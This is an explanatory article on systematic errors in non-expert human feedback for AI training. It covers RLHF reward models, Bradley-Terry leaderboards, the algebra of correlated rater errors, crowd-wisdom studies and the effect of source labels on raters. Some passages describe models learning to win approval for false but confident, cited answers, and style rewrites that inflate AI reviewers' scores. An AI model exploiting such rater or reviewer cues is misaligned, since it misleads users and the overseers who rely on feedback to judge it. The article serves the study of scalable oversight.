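# Systematic errors in non-expert human feedback for AI systems

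## What is non-expert feedback, and when is a rater's judgment an error?

Human feedback consists of people's judgments about an AI system's output, which developers use to train or evaluate the system. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first go through pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Without further training, a model mostly reproduces the patterns in that text, including harmful and useless ones. Developers therefore routinely recruit people, called raters, to compare the model's answers, and then train it further towards the answers the raters prefer, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters are contractors, workers on crowdsourcing sites and sometimes members of the public.

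A non-expert rater lacks the knowledge to check the content they are rating. A cardiologist, though highly educated, is a non-expert when rating an answer about tax law. Non-expert raters still have to choose, and they often rely on cues, which are easily seen features that people take as signs of quality, such as citations, named sources or a confident tone.

### From one comparison to a trained model

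*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the interface raters used at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The rater types a message, sees two answers, and picks the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continues from that answer.

One pair from a test set in that work shows how hard the choice can be. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other claims to have already searched, cites usa.gov and explains the Electoral College fluently, but it says there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 votes to win. The real figures are 538 and 270. A rater who does not remember them sees an unhelpful answer next to an explanation with a source. Anthropic researchers wrote the false answer on purpose, and the test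 set marks the admission of ignorance as better.

If the rater picks the explanation, that choice is recorded as one comparison, made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number estimating how much raters would like a given answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. The reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scored each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then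 shifted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it had started. The language model was therefore rewarded for whatever the raters had favoured, for good reasons or bad, on prompts that no rater had judged.

Anthropic's reward models gave the false answer in the election pair a much higher score, but that does not prove that they learned to do so from raters. Bai and colleagues point out that the reward models had trained only on answers written by AI models, so a trap written by a person may have been unfamiliar. InstructGPT is a clearer example of how raters could have influenced a model. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and went through the possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this comes partly from their instructions to raters to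 reward humility about what one knows. Raters may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward model may have learned to do the same, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the ranking of finished models

To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give answer A the score $s_A$ and answer B the score $s_B$. The Bradley-Terry model then sets the probability that a rater prefers A at

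$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

which is the same as saying that the log-odds of preferring A, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, equal $s_A - s_B$. Equal scores mean an even split. A gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer A.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' expressed preferences most probable. If 73 raters out of 100 choose the false account of the Electoral College, the fit places it one point above the honest answer. The formula has no term for truth, so the score measures approval. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the predicted percentages of rater choices matched the real ones. These models fit the raters' preferences well, but those preferences include mistakes as well as sound judgments.

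Developers also use this kind of judgment to rank finished models. Anthropic had raters chat with two models at once and converted the win rates into Elo scores, as used in chess. OpenAI's main evidence that InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 was that raters preferred its answers. Most of that evidence came from the same team of contractors whose comparisons had trained InstructGPT, though a second group, who had supplied no training data, preferred it at about the same rate. An error that raters share can affect both training and evaluation, so a model may learn the error and then be rated highly for it.

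Public leaderboards rank models by collecting people's preferences at scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote before seeing the models' names. By January 2024 it had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. The site, now called Arena, still uses Bradley-Terry scores, and its *FAQ* describes the rankings as "grounded in community judgment". According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one that a voter prefers the higher-scoring model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two assumptions behind the method, that the sample of match-ups is unbiased and that preferences are transitive, so that if model A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Both assumptions could hold even if the voters were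 wrong about the facts.

### Random error, shared error and taste

Raters may agree or disagree because of random error, shared error, or taste. Random errors come from things like misreading an answer or losing concentration. Their direction varies from rater to rater, so they tend to cancel out across many judgments. Shared errors are mistakes that many raters make in the same direction on the same items, as when a whole group trusts the answer with usa.gov in it. Taste covers cases where nobody is wrong, such as when one rater prefers bullet points and another prefers prose, because no fact settles which is better.

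The post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) states the first two more formally. It treats the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, since the same person may answer differently on different days. Drawing enough samples overcomes the noise in that distribution. Robustness to systematic error is a separate requirement, because if the distribution puts most of its weight on the wrong answer, more samples only confirm that answer.

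Real data rarely show why raters disagree. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to re-judge a random sample of Arena votes and check facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per item. These experts agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of match-ups and 90% in the other, while the public voters agreed with an expert between 73% and 83% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed the experts' disagreement mostly to prompts with no right answer, where the choice is a matter of taste. They attributed the public's extra disagreement, about five to ten points, mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

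That reading is plausible, but the percentages don't show whether the missed errors were random or shared. In both sets the public chose the stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, less often than the experts did (81% against 87% and 89% in one, 76% against 83% and 89% in the other). Voters who shared a preference for some feature of the weaker models' answers would produce this pattern, but so would careless voters with no shared preference, because random noise pulls any win rate towards 50%. Telling these explanations apart requires the votes on each item, ideally linked to individual voters, and the data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* came without voter identities.

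The concern here is with judgments that have a right answer, including those where nobody could see it at the time.

### What a rating is supposed to be

Even when a question isn't a matter of taste, calling a rater's judgment an error requires a standard, and developers seldom say which one they mean. This applies even to a rater who approves an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that raters might play.

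On the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. A rater errs by choosing differently than the designers would have, and the designers can overrule the choice. On the evidence model, raters supply independent evidence, so a rater who approves a wrong dose has erred whatever the designers think. The evidence may also concern what a community believes or values, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive, and a rater then errs by misjudging the community. On the authority model, raters decide because of who they are, a representative sample of the public that Coyne likens to a "mini-legislature". Their choice settles the matter within reasonable limits, so "error" has almost no meaning on this model, even if an outsider dislikes the outcome.

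Coyne applies the evidence model to questions of factual accuracy, such as medication dosage, on the grounds that designers have no epistemic advantage over raters. This is a weak reason for listening to raters, since a layperson who cannot check a dose has no advantage over the designers either. Coyne's rule for choosing raters under the evidence model is a stronger reason, because it favours people with domain knowledge. The extension model can lead to the same conclusion. If the designers simply want true answers, a false judgment also departs from their wishes, and Coyne accepts that they should then choose raters for their ability to track the truth.

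In practice, one click can mix all of this together. OpenAI instructed raters in its final evaluations to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne observes that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness, but they reversed the order for the final evaluations. A contractor who preferred a useful answer with a false detail may have followed the training instructions exactly. That contractor would have made no error by the standard of extension, but the comparison would still have rewarded the false detail.

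### Judging a model that has more knowledge than its raters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the problem in *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda. A model produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle, "even if this is not immediately discernible", so the standard for judging them is fixed in advance. One or more people with less expertise on the task than the model express preferences about these outputs, perhaps also stating how confident they are. Other AI systems may help the raters, but those are also less expert than the model being trained. Developers then use the resulting judgments to align the model, and the question is how to make its outputs good despite the raters' limits.

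AISI gives the example of code. A rater who only reads a program often cannot tell whether it will work, although running it would settle much of the question. A right answer exists, but the rater cannot see it. Research on such cases is called scalable oversight. AISI treats its part of this research as a mechanism design problem, in which the aim is to find rules for pooling, weighting or discussing judgments that get a reliable result from fallible people.

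Some of the causes of systematic error that AISI lists fit its assumptions better than others. Limited attention and flawed reasoning keep raters from reaching an answer that exists. "Moral blind spots" count as errors only if the moral question has an answer that someone could in principle know, or if the raters are reporting a community's view and get it wrong. Idiosyncratic prior beliefs cause systematic errors in one person's judgments, but across a large and varied group these errors behave like random ones.

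### Two early policies on raters

How much weight one person's convictions carry depends on who does the rating, and in 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in nearly opposite ways. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. It measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, how well they replied to delicate prompts, and how well they said they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups. The researchers used a soft cutoff of 75% for agreement. They then wrote detailed instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Coyne classes this as the extension model, and Ouyang and colleagues more or less agree, since they describe the process as aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

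The screening did not test subject knowledge. Raters were generally told to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but this helps only when they notice that they lack it. The screened raters did not agree with one another more often than the unscreened comparison group did (73% of the time versus 77%). Most comparisons had only one rater, to limit costs, so there was usually no second judgment to check the first against.

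Bai and colleagues filtered much less. They found that roughly 20 prolific workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had produced about 80% of their data. They judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They banned a few who did very poor work, but did not select on agreement, and let raters decide what "helpful" meant. They said they hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller set with stricter checks. Coyne interprets this as the evidence model.

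When Anthropic's researchers later judged a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor. Some of the disagreement must be taste, and some must be random error that averages out in a large dataset. But they also report a systematic error. They had told raters that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. Raters could have caught this by clicking the links, which takes a second and no expertise. Collecting more ratings from people who don't check links would not have corrected the error.

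## When does averaging many raters remove their errors?

Developers may have five raters judge each item instead of one, hoping that their mistakes will cancel. This can fail when raters share the same error, as when Anthropic's raters often preferred answers with dead web links. In other cases, small groups of non-experts have sometimes matched a trained expert. The result depends on how correlated the raters' errors are, which can be made exact with a little algebra.

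### The error of an average score

Suppose $n$ raters score the same answer for accuracy, and the answer deserves a true score $t$. Rater $i$ gives the score

$$x_i = t + b + e_i$$

Here $b$ is a bias common to all raters, for instance $+1$ if the whole group rates one point too high. The rest of each rater's error, $e_i$, has mean zero and variance $s^2$. The correlation between any two raters' $e_i$ is $r$, which ranges from 0, where one rater's deviation gives no information about another's, to 1, where the deviations are identical.

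The average of the scores is $t + b$ plus the average of the $e_i$. The bias comes through untouched, because the average of $n$ copies of $b$ is $b$. The variance of the remaining part takes one more step. The variance of a sum equals all the individual variances, $n$ of them at $s^2$ each, plus a covariance of $rs^2$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of raters. Dividing by $n^2$ turns the sum into an average:

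$$\frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

The mean squared error is the squared bias plus this variance:

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

Only the fraction $(1-r)/n$ shrinks as the developer hires more raters. On a ten-point scale with $b = 1$, $s = 2$ and $r = 0.1$, a single rater has a mean squared error of 5. Averaging ten raters reduces it to 1.76 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.44, but no number of raters can bring it below 1.4. The first nine extra raters remove about ten times as much error as the next ninety.

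The term $b^2$ often comes from something that all the raters heard or read. Mind Matters (2020) recounts a case in which Jack Treynor, a finance writer, asked students to guess the number of beans in a jar. Their average was 871, which was very close. Treynor then advised them to allow for air space at the top and for the thinness of the plastic, and the average rose to 979.2, an error of 15%. He had not meant to mislead anyone, but he wrote that the cautions seemed to have caused "some shared error". Instructions to raters can do the same. OpenAI's researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had asked raters to reward humility.

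The term $s^2r$ covers errors that raters share on a particular item but that change direction from one item to the next. Suppose raters score answers with citations too high and answers without them too low. Over a varied set of answers the two shifts may cancel, making $b$ zero, but on any one answer all the raters share the same shift. The deviation $e_i$ is then the sum of this shared shift and an individual part, and averaging reduces only the individual part. The fraction of the variance that comes from the shared shift is $r$.

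Both terms describe shared error, but they affect comparisons between two answers differently. A constant bias, such as every rater scoring both answers a point too high, leaves the gap between them unchanged, and so the choice stays the same. A shift in favour of whichever answer has citations widens or narrows the gap, so it can change the choice. For a developer who trains on comparisons, $r$ is therefore usually the bigger problem.

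A rater's personal quirk, such as always scoring harshly, counts towards $s^2$ in this formula and cancels in a crowd whose other members have different quirks. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) summarises the research as finding that the average of one person's first and second guesses is usually at least slightly better than the first guess, but that asking several people helps more. The formula accounts for this because two guesses by the same person share the same habits, so $r$ between them is high.

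### The effective number of raters

Another way to see the cost of correlation is to ask how many fully independent raters would give an average with the same variance. Independent raters give a variance of $s^2/n$, so the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.1$ between raters, ten raters are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. Adding more raters cannot raise the equivalent number of independent raters above $1/r$, which is 10 here. The limit is 2 for a correlation of 0.5, and 100 even for a correlation of 0.01.

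The relevant correlation is between raters' errors, which a developer can't observe without knowing the true scores. Raters' scores also correlate when everyone is right, so high agreement can come from careful raters or from raters who all made the same mistake.

### Condorcet's jury theorem, in both directions

Comparisons produce votes instead of scores. The classic result about votes comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group choosing between two options, one of them right. Each member votes independently and is right with probability $p$. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches one if $p$ is above one half and zero if $p$ is below one half.

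If $n$ voters are each right with probability $p$, independently of one another, the share of right votes settles near $p$ as $n$ grows, with a typical deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Once that deviation is small compared with the distance between $p$ and one half, the majority is almost always right if $p$ is above one half and almost always wrong if it is below. With 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the figures are 25% and 2%. If each is right exactly 50% of the time, the majority is also right 50% of the time, however many people vote.

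The theorem supports voting only when $p$ exceeds one half on the item at hand. Raters who choose correctly on three quarters of all comparisons may still be right less than half the time on a particular group of them, and adding raters on that group makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

### A crowd in which some raters follow a cue

In a made-up example, each item pairs a right answer with a wrong one, and one of the two has a cue, such as a citation. A share $h = 0.4$ of the raters are cue-followers, who always pick the answer with the citation. The other 60% are careful raters, who check the content and are right 70% of the time, independently of one another. The right answer has the citation in 80% of items.

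Where the cue helps, every cue-follower is right, along with 70% of the careful raters, so a rater drawn at random is right with probability $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.82$. Where the cue misleads, every cue-follower is wrong, and the probability is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Across all items, the probability is $0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.42 = 0.74$.

Condorcet's theorem now works in both directions at once. On the 80% of items where the cue helps, 0.82 is above one half and a large crowd is nearly always right. On the other 20%, 0.42 is below one half and a large crowd is nearly always wrong. With a majority vote, the results by crowd size are:

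| Raters per item | Right where the cue helps | Right where the cue misleads | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 42% | 74% |
| 3 | 91% | 38% | 81% |
| 11 | 99% | 29% | 85% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 5% | 81% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Overall accuracy peaks at 11 raters and then declines. Small crowds get some misleading items right by chance, when they happen to include enough careful raters, but this happens less often in large crowds. Adding raters past the peak doesn't improve accuracy on easy items and lowers it on misleading ones.

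A very large crowd is right 80% of the time, exactly as often as the cue. It performs as if every rater had followed the citation, although 60% of them were checking the content. If all the raters had been careful, a crowd of 101 would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. On a misleading item, the votes split only 58 to 42 in favor of the wrong answer, but another large crowd from the same pool would return the same verdict, so a developer who repeated the exercise as a check would be falsely reassured.

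In this example, whether one rater is right on an item correlates at about 0.13 with whether another rater is right, only because the cue pushes both of them the same way. This correlation caps the effective number of raters at about 7.5.

The crowd recovers when careful raters are numerous enough to outvote the cue-followers on misleading items, that is, when $(1-h)p > 0.5$, where $p$ is now the careful rater's accuracy. Rearranging gives

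$$h < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

With $p = 0.7$, the limit on $h$ is about 29%. Whether a large crowd gets misleading items wrong depends on $h$ and $p$, while how often the cue misleads affects only the number of such items. Just below the limit, accuracy improves slowly as raters are added. At $h = 0.25$, a single rater is right on 52.5% of misleading items, a crowd of 101 on only 69%, and a crowd of 1,001 on about 94%.

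The share of cue-followers a crowd can tolerate depends heavily on how accurate the careful raters are. If the careful raters are right 90% of the time, the crowd can tolerate 44% cue-followers. At 60% accuracy it can tolerate 17%, and at 52%, only 4%. Non-experts who lack the knowledge to check an answer may do little better than a coin toss even when they take great care, and then a small share of raters who follow a citation can decide the vote.

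Real raters don't fall neatly into two types, but the results are the same if each rater follows the cue on a random 40% of items and checks the content on the rest. The results depend more on the assumption that careful raters make independent mistakes. If careful raters tend to get the same difficult claims wrong, the crowd does worse than the table suggests. The problem also arises when each comparison has only one rater, as most did for InstructGPT, because the reward model pools raters' judgments when it learns from thousands of similar comparisons.

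### Small crowds that matched experts

The best-known evidence for pooling non-experts' labels comes from language research. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to label text for five tasks, with ten people labelling each item, and compared the results with expert labels.

In the most detailed test, people read 100 news headlines and scored each from 0 to 100 for six emotions, plus a score for how positive or negative it was overall. Six experts had already done the same. Snow and colleagues measured quality as the correlation between one person's scores and the average of the other experts' scores. Across the six emotions, this correlation averaged 0.42 for individual non-experts and 0.58 for individual experts. When non-experts' scores were averaged together, it took a mean of four people across all seven scores to match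 one expert. Anger, disgust and sadness took two, joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, ten non-experts reached 0.69, just short of one expert's 0.71. The whole set of 7,000 scores cost two dollars.

The results were similar on the other tasks. When non-experts judged whether one sentence follows from another (for example, whether "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump"), the majority of ten matched the official label 89.7% of the time. Experts agreed with one another 91% and 96% of the time on different parts of the data. When non-experts judged which of two events in a text happened first, the majority matched the experts' label on 94% of pairs. In a third task, people decided whether "president" in a passage meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority disagreed with the official label on one of 177 passages, by nine votes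 to one. The majority was right, because the passage was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya and he was officially labeled as the head of a company.

Snow and colleagues also trained simple emotion-scoring programs, some on one expert's labels and some on a single non-expert label per headline. The programs trained on non-expert labels did better on five of the seven scores. The researchers suggest this may be because each person, expert or not, has a strong individual bias, and the non-expert labels come from several people whose biases partly offset one another. In the formula, an expert who labels everything alone has a small random error, but no other rater's quirks offset their own.

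These results are strong evidence about tasks that any fluent reader can do. Anyone who can read English can judge whether a headline is sad, so errors come mostly from inattention and differences in taste, which vary between people. Snow and colleagues chose the tasks partly because non-experts could learn them. Laypeople judging a drug dose all lack the relevant knowledge, so averaging their answers may not remove their errors.

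### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

News is closer to the situation of an AI rater, since readers often can't tell whether a story is true. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) obtained a list of articles that Facebook's algorithms had picked out as widely shared, possibly false, or about civic or health topics. They drew 207 at random from those that made a factual claim in the headline or opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles, spending about 36 seconds on each. They saw only the headline and opening, except that half also saw the publisher's web domain.

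The fact-checkers agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.62 between any two of them. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) about half the time. Allen and colleagues used 0.62 as the benchmark for the laypeople. Crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans needed eight members who saw the publisher, or twelve who did not, for their correlation with the fact-checkers to be not significantly below the benchmark. With 22 members who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above it.

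Part of this match comes from the choice of benchmark. The laypeople's 0.66 is a correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, which cancels some of their individual noise, while the 0.62 is between one fact-checker and another. By the algebra above, a fourth fact-checker of the same quality would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. Allen and colleagues also recruited four journalists as a check, and their average correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average. The crowd came close to one professional, at a cost of about 90 cents an article, but fell short of a professional panel.

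The crowds also stopped improving early. Allen and colleagues measured how often a crowd rated a random true article higher than a random article that was not true. For raters who saw the publisher, this figure levelled off at 86% with about 26 raters. The formula predicts a ceiling when errors correlate, but disagreement among the fact-checkers also lowers it. Where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the crowd reached between 90% and 92%. The remaining shortfall from 100% is the part most likely to reflect shared error, though it could also include cases where the fact-checkers were unanimous and wrong.

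Laypeople who knew more about politics agreed more with the fact-checkers, as did those who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking. Using only the better half of the laypeople roughly halved the number needed to match the benchmark, but in crowds of 26 it brought no significant improvement over the mixed crowd. This is the pattern to expect if selection mainly reduced random error, which a crowd of 26 had already largely averaged away.

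The result did not depend on political balance. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but the performance of a crowd of 26 Democrats did not differ significantly from that of a balanced crowd of the same size. Balance still guards against deliberate distortion. Allen and colleagues argue that if partisans distort their ratings, they probably do so symmetrically, so the distortions would cancel in a balanced group. In the formula, half the raters would have a bias of $+b$ and half $-b$, for an average of zero. With a 70 to 30 split, the average bias would be $0.4b$. Allen and colleagues note that the two American parties are roughly equal in size and warn that elsewhere a majority might certify untruths about a minority. Biases toward citations and confident prose are harder to balance. A developer can recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but there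 is no obvious supply of people who instinctively distrust an answer because it cites usa.gov or sounds confident.

### Football bettors who agreed on the wrong team

Gambling is a strong test of whether incentives and experience can correct a shared error, because bettors lose money when they are wrong and find out within days. People who bet on American football mostly bet against a point spread, a handicap that the bookmaker sets to try to make both teams equally attractive bets. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays only if the team wins by more than seven.

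Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, had fans wager over $20,000 across a National Football League season. The researchers altered the spreads against the favourites, which made underdogs the better bet. The crowd still picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when the bettors knew about the alteration. The bias also grew as the season went on, which the researchers consider consistent with how people explain wins and losses, since those explanations can reward trusting intuition.

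Simmons later explained the mechanism on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. A bettor's first impression is about who will win the game and ignores the spread. The likely winner is usually the favourite, and people rarely abandon a first impression. Bettors share the error because the easier question of who will win has the same answer for all of them. Raters make the same kind of substitution when they cannot judge whether a medical answer is right and instead judge which answer looks better researched.

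In observational data from real betting, Shank (*NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*) finds that the percentage of wagers on the favourite rises as more people bet on a game. Condorcet's theorem alone does not explain this rise. If the extra bettors came from the same pool and chose independently, the share picking the favourite would settle at a fixed level, and only the reliability of the majority would change. The rise suggests that popular games attract a different sort of bettor, perhaps more casual, or that bettors influence one another. Shank's finding does not show which explanation is right.

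When Simmons and colleagues asked a crowd to estimate the difference in points between the teams, instead of choosing a side against the spread, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The fans already had the relevant knowledge, but the choice format let them avoid using it. Similarly, a better question can help AI raters use knowledge they have, such as whether a link works, but it can't give them knowledge they lack, such as pharmacology.

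### Different errors, and the case of AI reviewers

If $r$ is the problem, a developer might do better with raters who make different errors than with raters who are each slightly more accurate. Two experiments in *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) support this. In one, 947 people forecast inflation, and in the other, 1,198 people played a controlled estimation game. Some participants chose their own decision aid, while others received one of the same aids at random. The crowds that chose were more accurate because their members used a variety of aids and so made a variety of errors, not because more of them used the best aid.

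The opposite case is a panel whose members all learned from similar data. Some conferences now let AI models review scientific papers, and defenders of the practice note that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent. In experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from a different set of reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that how error is distributed matters more than its total amount. Human biases vary across people with different expertise, so they partly cancel when a committee pools the reviews. AI models trained on similar data are likely to share biases, which pooling does not remove. In the formula, human reviewers have a large $s$ and a small $r$, and AI reviewers have a large $r$.

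Data from Baumann and colleagues fit this account. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and at only 0.15 with human scores. If that 0.49 were entirely shared error, the effective number of AI reviewers could not exceed about two, however many models a conference used. Some of it may be real agreement about quality, but then the AI scores should also correlate more strongly with human scores. The AI reviewers also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for OpenAI's model and 6.1 for Anthropic's, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. That bias matters little on its own, because a conference could raise its bar for acceptance.

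They also had a language model rewrite 60 papers without adding new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the rewrites raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale. The rewriting mostly altered style, adding emphatic words such as "robust" and hedges such as "suggests". So the same surface features swayed several reviewing models, and an author who finds edits that raise one model's scores can use them on the whole panel.

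The claim that human errors cancel has weaker support. Baumann and colleagues argue for it without measuring how far human reviewers' errors correlate. Their closest evidence comes from 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, that each had at least one human review and at least one review that a detection tool had labelled as AI-generated. When they compared a random accepted paper with a random rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average score 82% of the time using human scores and 71% using AI scores. But acceptance is a weak standard of truth because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews. If they gave less weight to reviews that sounded generic, human scores would predict decisions better even if they were no more accurate. Baumann and colleagues also note that no ground truth for paper quality exists.

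Their argument also depends on reviewers having different areas of expertise, as scientific reviewers can. The non-expert raters who train AI models may all lack the same knowledge, follow the same instructions and see the same citation, which would make them more like the AI panel than the human one. Baumann and colleagues raise the possibility that human reviewers who see AI output before forming a view will start to resemble one another. A developer who gives every rater the same AI assistant therefore risks reducing the effective number of raters, even if the actual number stays the same.

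## How far do source labels, citations and authority sway raters?

If a crowd's careful members are right 70% of the time, the crowd gets misleading items wrong once more than about 29% of its members follow the cue. Whether real raters come near that share depends on how strongly people respond to signs of a good source. Psychologists have studied that response for decades in their work on persuasion.

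### Judging the source when the argument is hard to check

Two theories from around 1980 give similar accounts of how a source's authority persuades people. In Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, a person can weigh the arguments in a message (systematic processing) or apply a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right" (heuristic processing). In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people change their minds by a central route when they think a message through, and by a peripheral route when they respond to cues such as the speaker's standing. Both theories predict that people rely on cues when they can't evaluate the argument or have no reason to make the effort. Chaiken's model also predicts that people stop scrutinising a message once they are as sure as they want to be, which happens sooner when they trust the source.

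Non-expert raters lack the ability by definition, and raters who earn a flat sum per item may lack the reason as well.

Relying on a source is often sensible. Suppose a rater who knows no pharmacology compares two answers about a drug interaction, and only one cites a health agency. If the cited answer is right in 80% of such pairs, the rater does better by picking it than by reading closely, which would give 50% accuracy. Even a rater who could judge the content correctly 70% of the time would do better by following the citation. The drawback is at the group level, because a crowd that follows the citation is never right more often than the citation itself. A developer who pays bonuses for individual accuracy may therefore push raters towards following citations.

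### The same comments under five authorship labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested whether an authorship label changes how people judge the same argument. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and kept 505 of them. Each person read 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy. One comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants rated the logical accuracy of each comment from 1 to 5.

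The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five groups. Four groups read that all the comments came from a human, from AI, from a human with AI assistance, or from AI with human assistance. The fifth read nothing about authorship. In reality, people had written all the comments with AI help. Three language models rated the same comments under the same labels. The average ratings were:

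| Label | People, sound comments | People, fallacious comments | GPT-5.2, fallacious | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fallacious | Claude Sonnet 4.5, fallacious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 2.58 | 2.29 | 2.18 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 2.29 | 2.16 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 2.66 | 2.43 | 2.20 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 2.83 | 2.41 | 2.22 |

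Labelling fallacious comments as human-written raised their ratings by almost one point. The gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments was 1.47 points with no label and 0.42 with a human label. Ratings with an AI label did not differ significantly from those with no label, so the effect came from participants favouring human authorship, with no sign that they penalised AI. The label "human with AI assistance" raised ratings as much as the human label, apparently because participants took it to mean that AI had polished a human's ideas. They took "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse.

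Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, although they had room to rise on a five-point scale. Chaiken's stopping rule would explain this. People who look harder find more mistakes only if there are mistakes to find, so a label that makes people look less hard would change their ratings of flawed comments but not of sound ones. People in the human and human-with-AI groups also spent less time on the comments, which fits this explanation. They took about 25 minutes, compared with 28 in the other groups, a difference of about six seconds per comment. Nahar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shallower processing. The difference is suggestive, but the researchers didn't control how long people spent, and people may read faster when they agree with a comment.

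Participants who saw no label were slightly less confident when rating fallacious comments than when rating sound ones (3.82 against 3.93 out of 5), which could have served as a warning sign. In the labelled groups, that difference was not significant.

The label effect was large, but fallacious comments with a human label still scored lower on average (3.35) than sound comments with an AI label (3.81). If raters had to choose between a typical pair of that kind, most would probably still pick the sound comment, but by a much smaller margin. Participants were more lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas than towards slippery slopes, so some pairs are harder than others, and a label might tip the majority on the hardest ones.

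Nahar and colleagues chose fallacies because judging them needs no outside knowledge. Their participants had just read a short introduction to logical fallacies and could in principle have caught every flaw, although even expert annotators disagree a lot about these comments. The experiment is therefore mostly about people who could have checked the reasoning but didn't. Raters who can't check it have less to weigh against the label.

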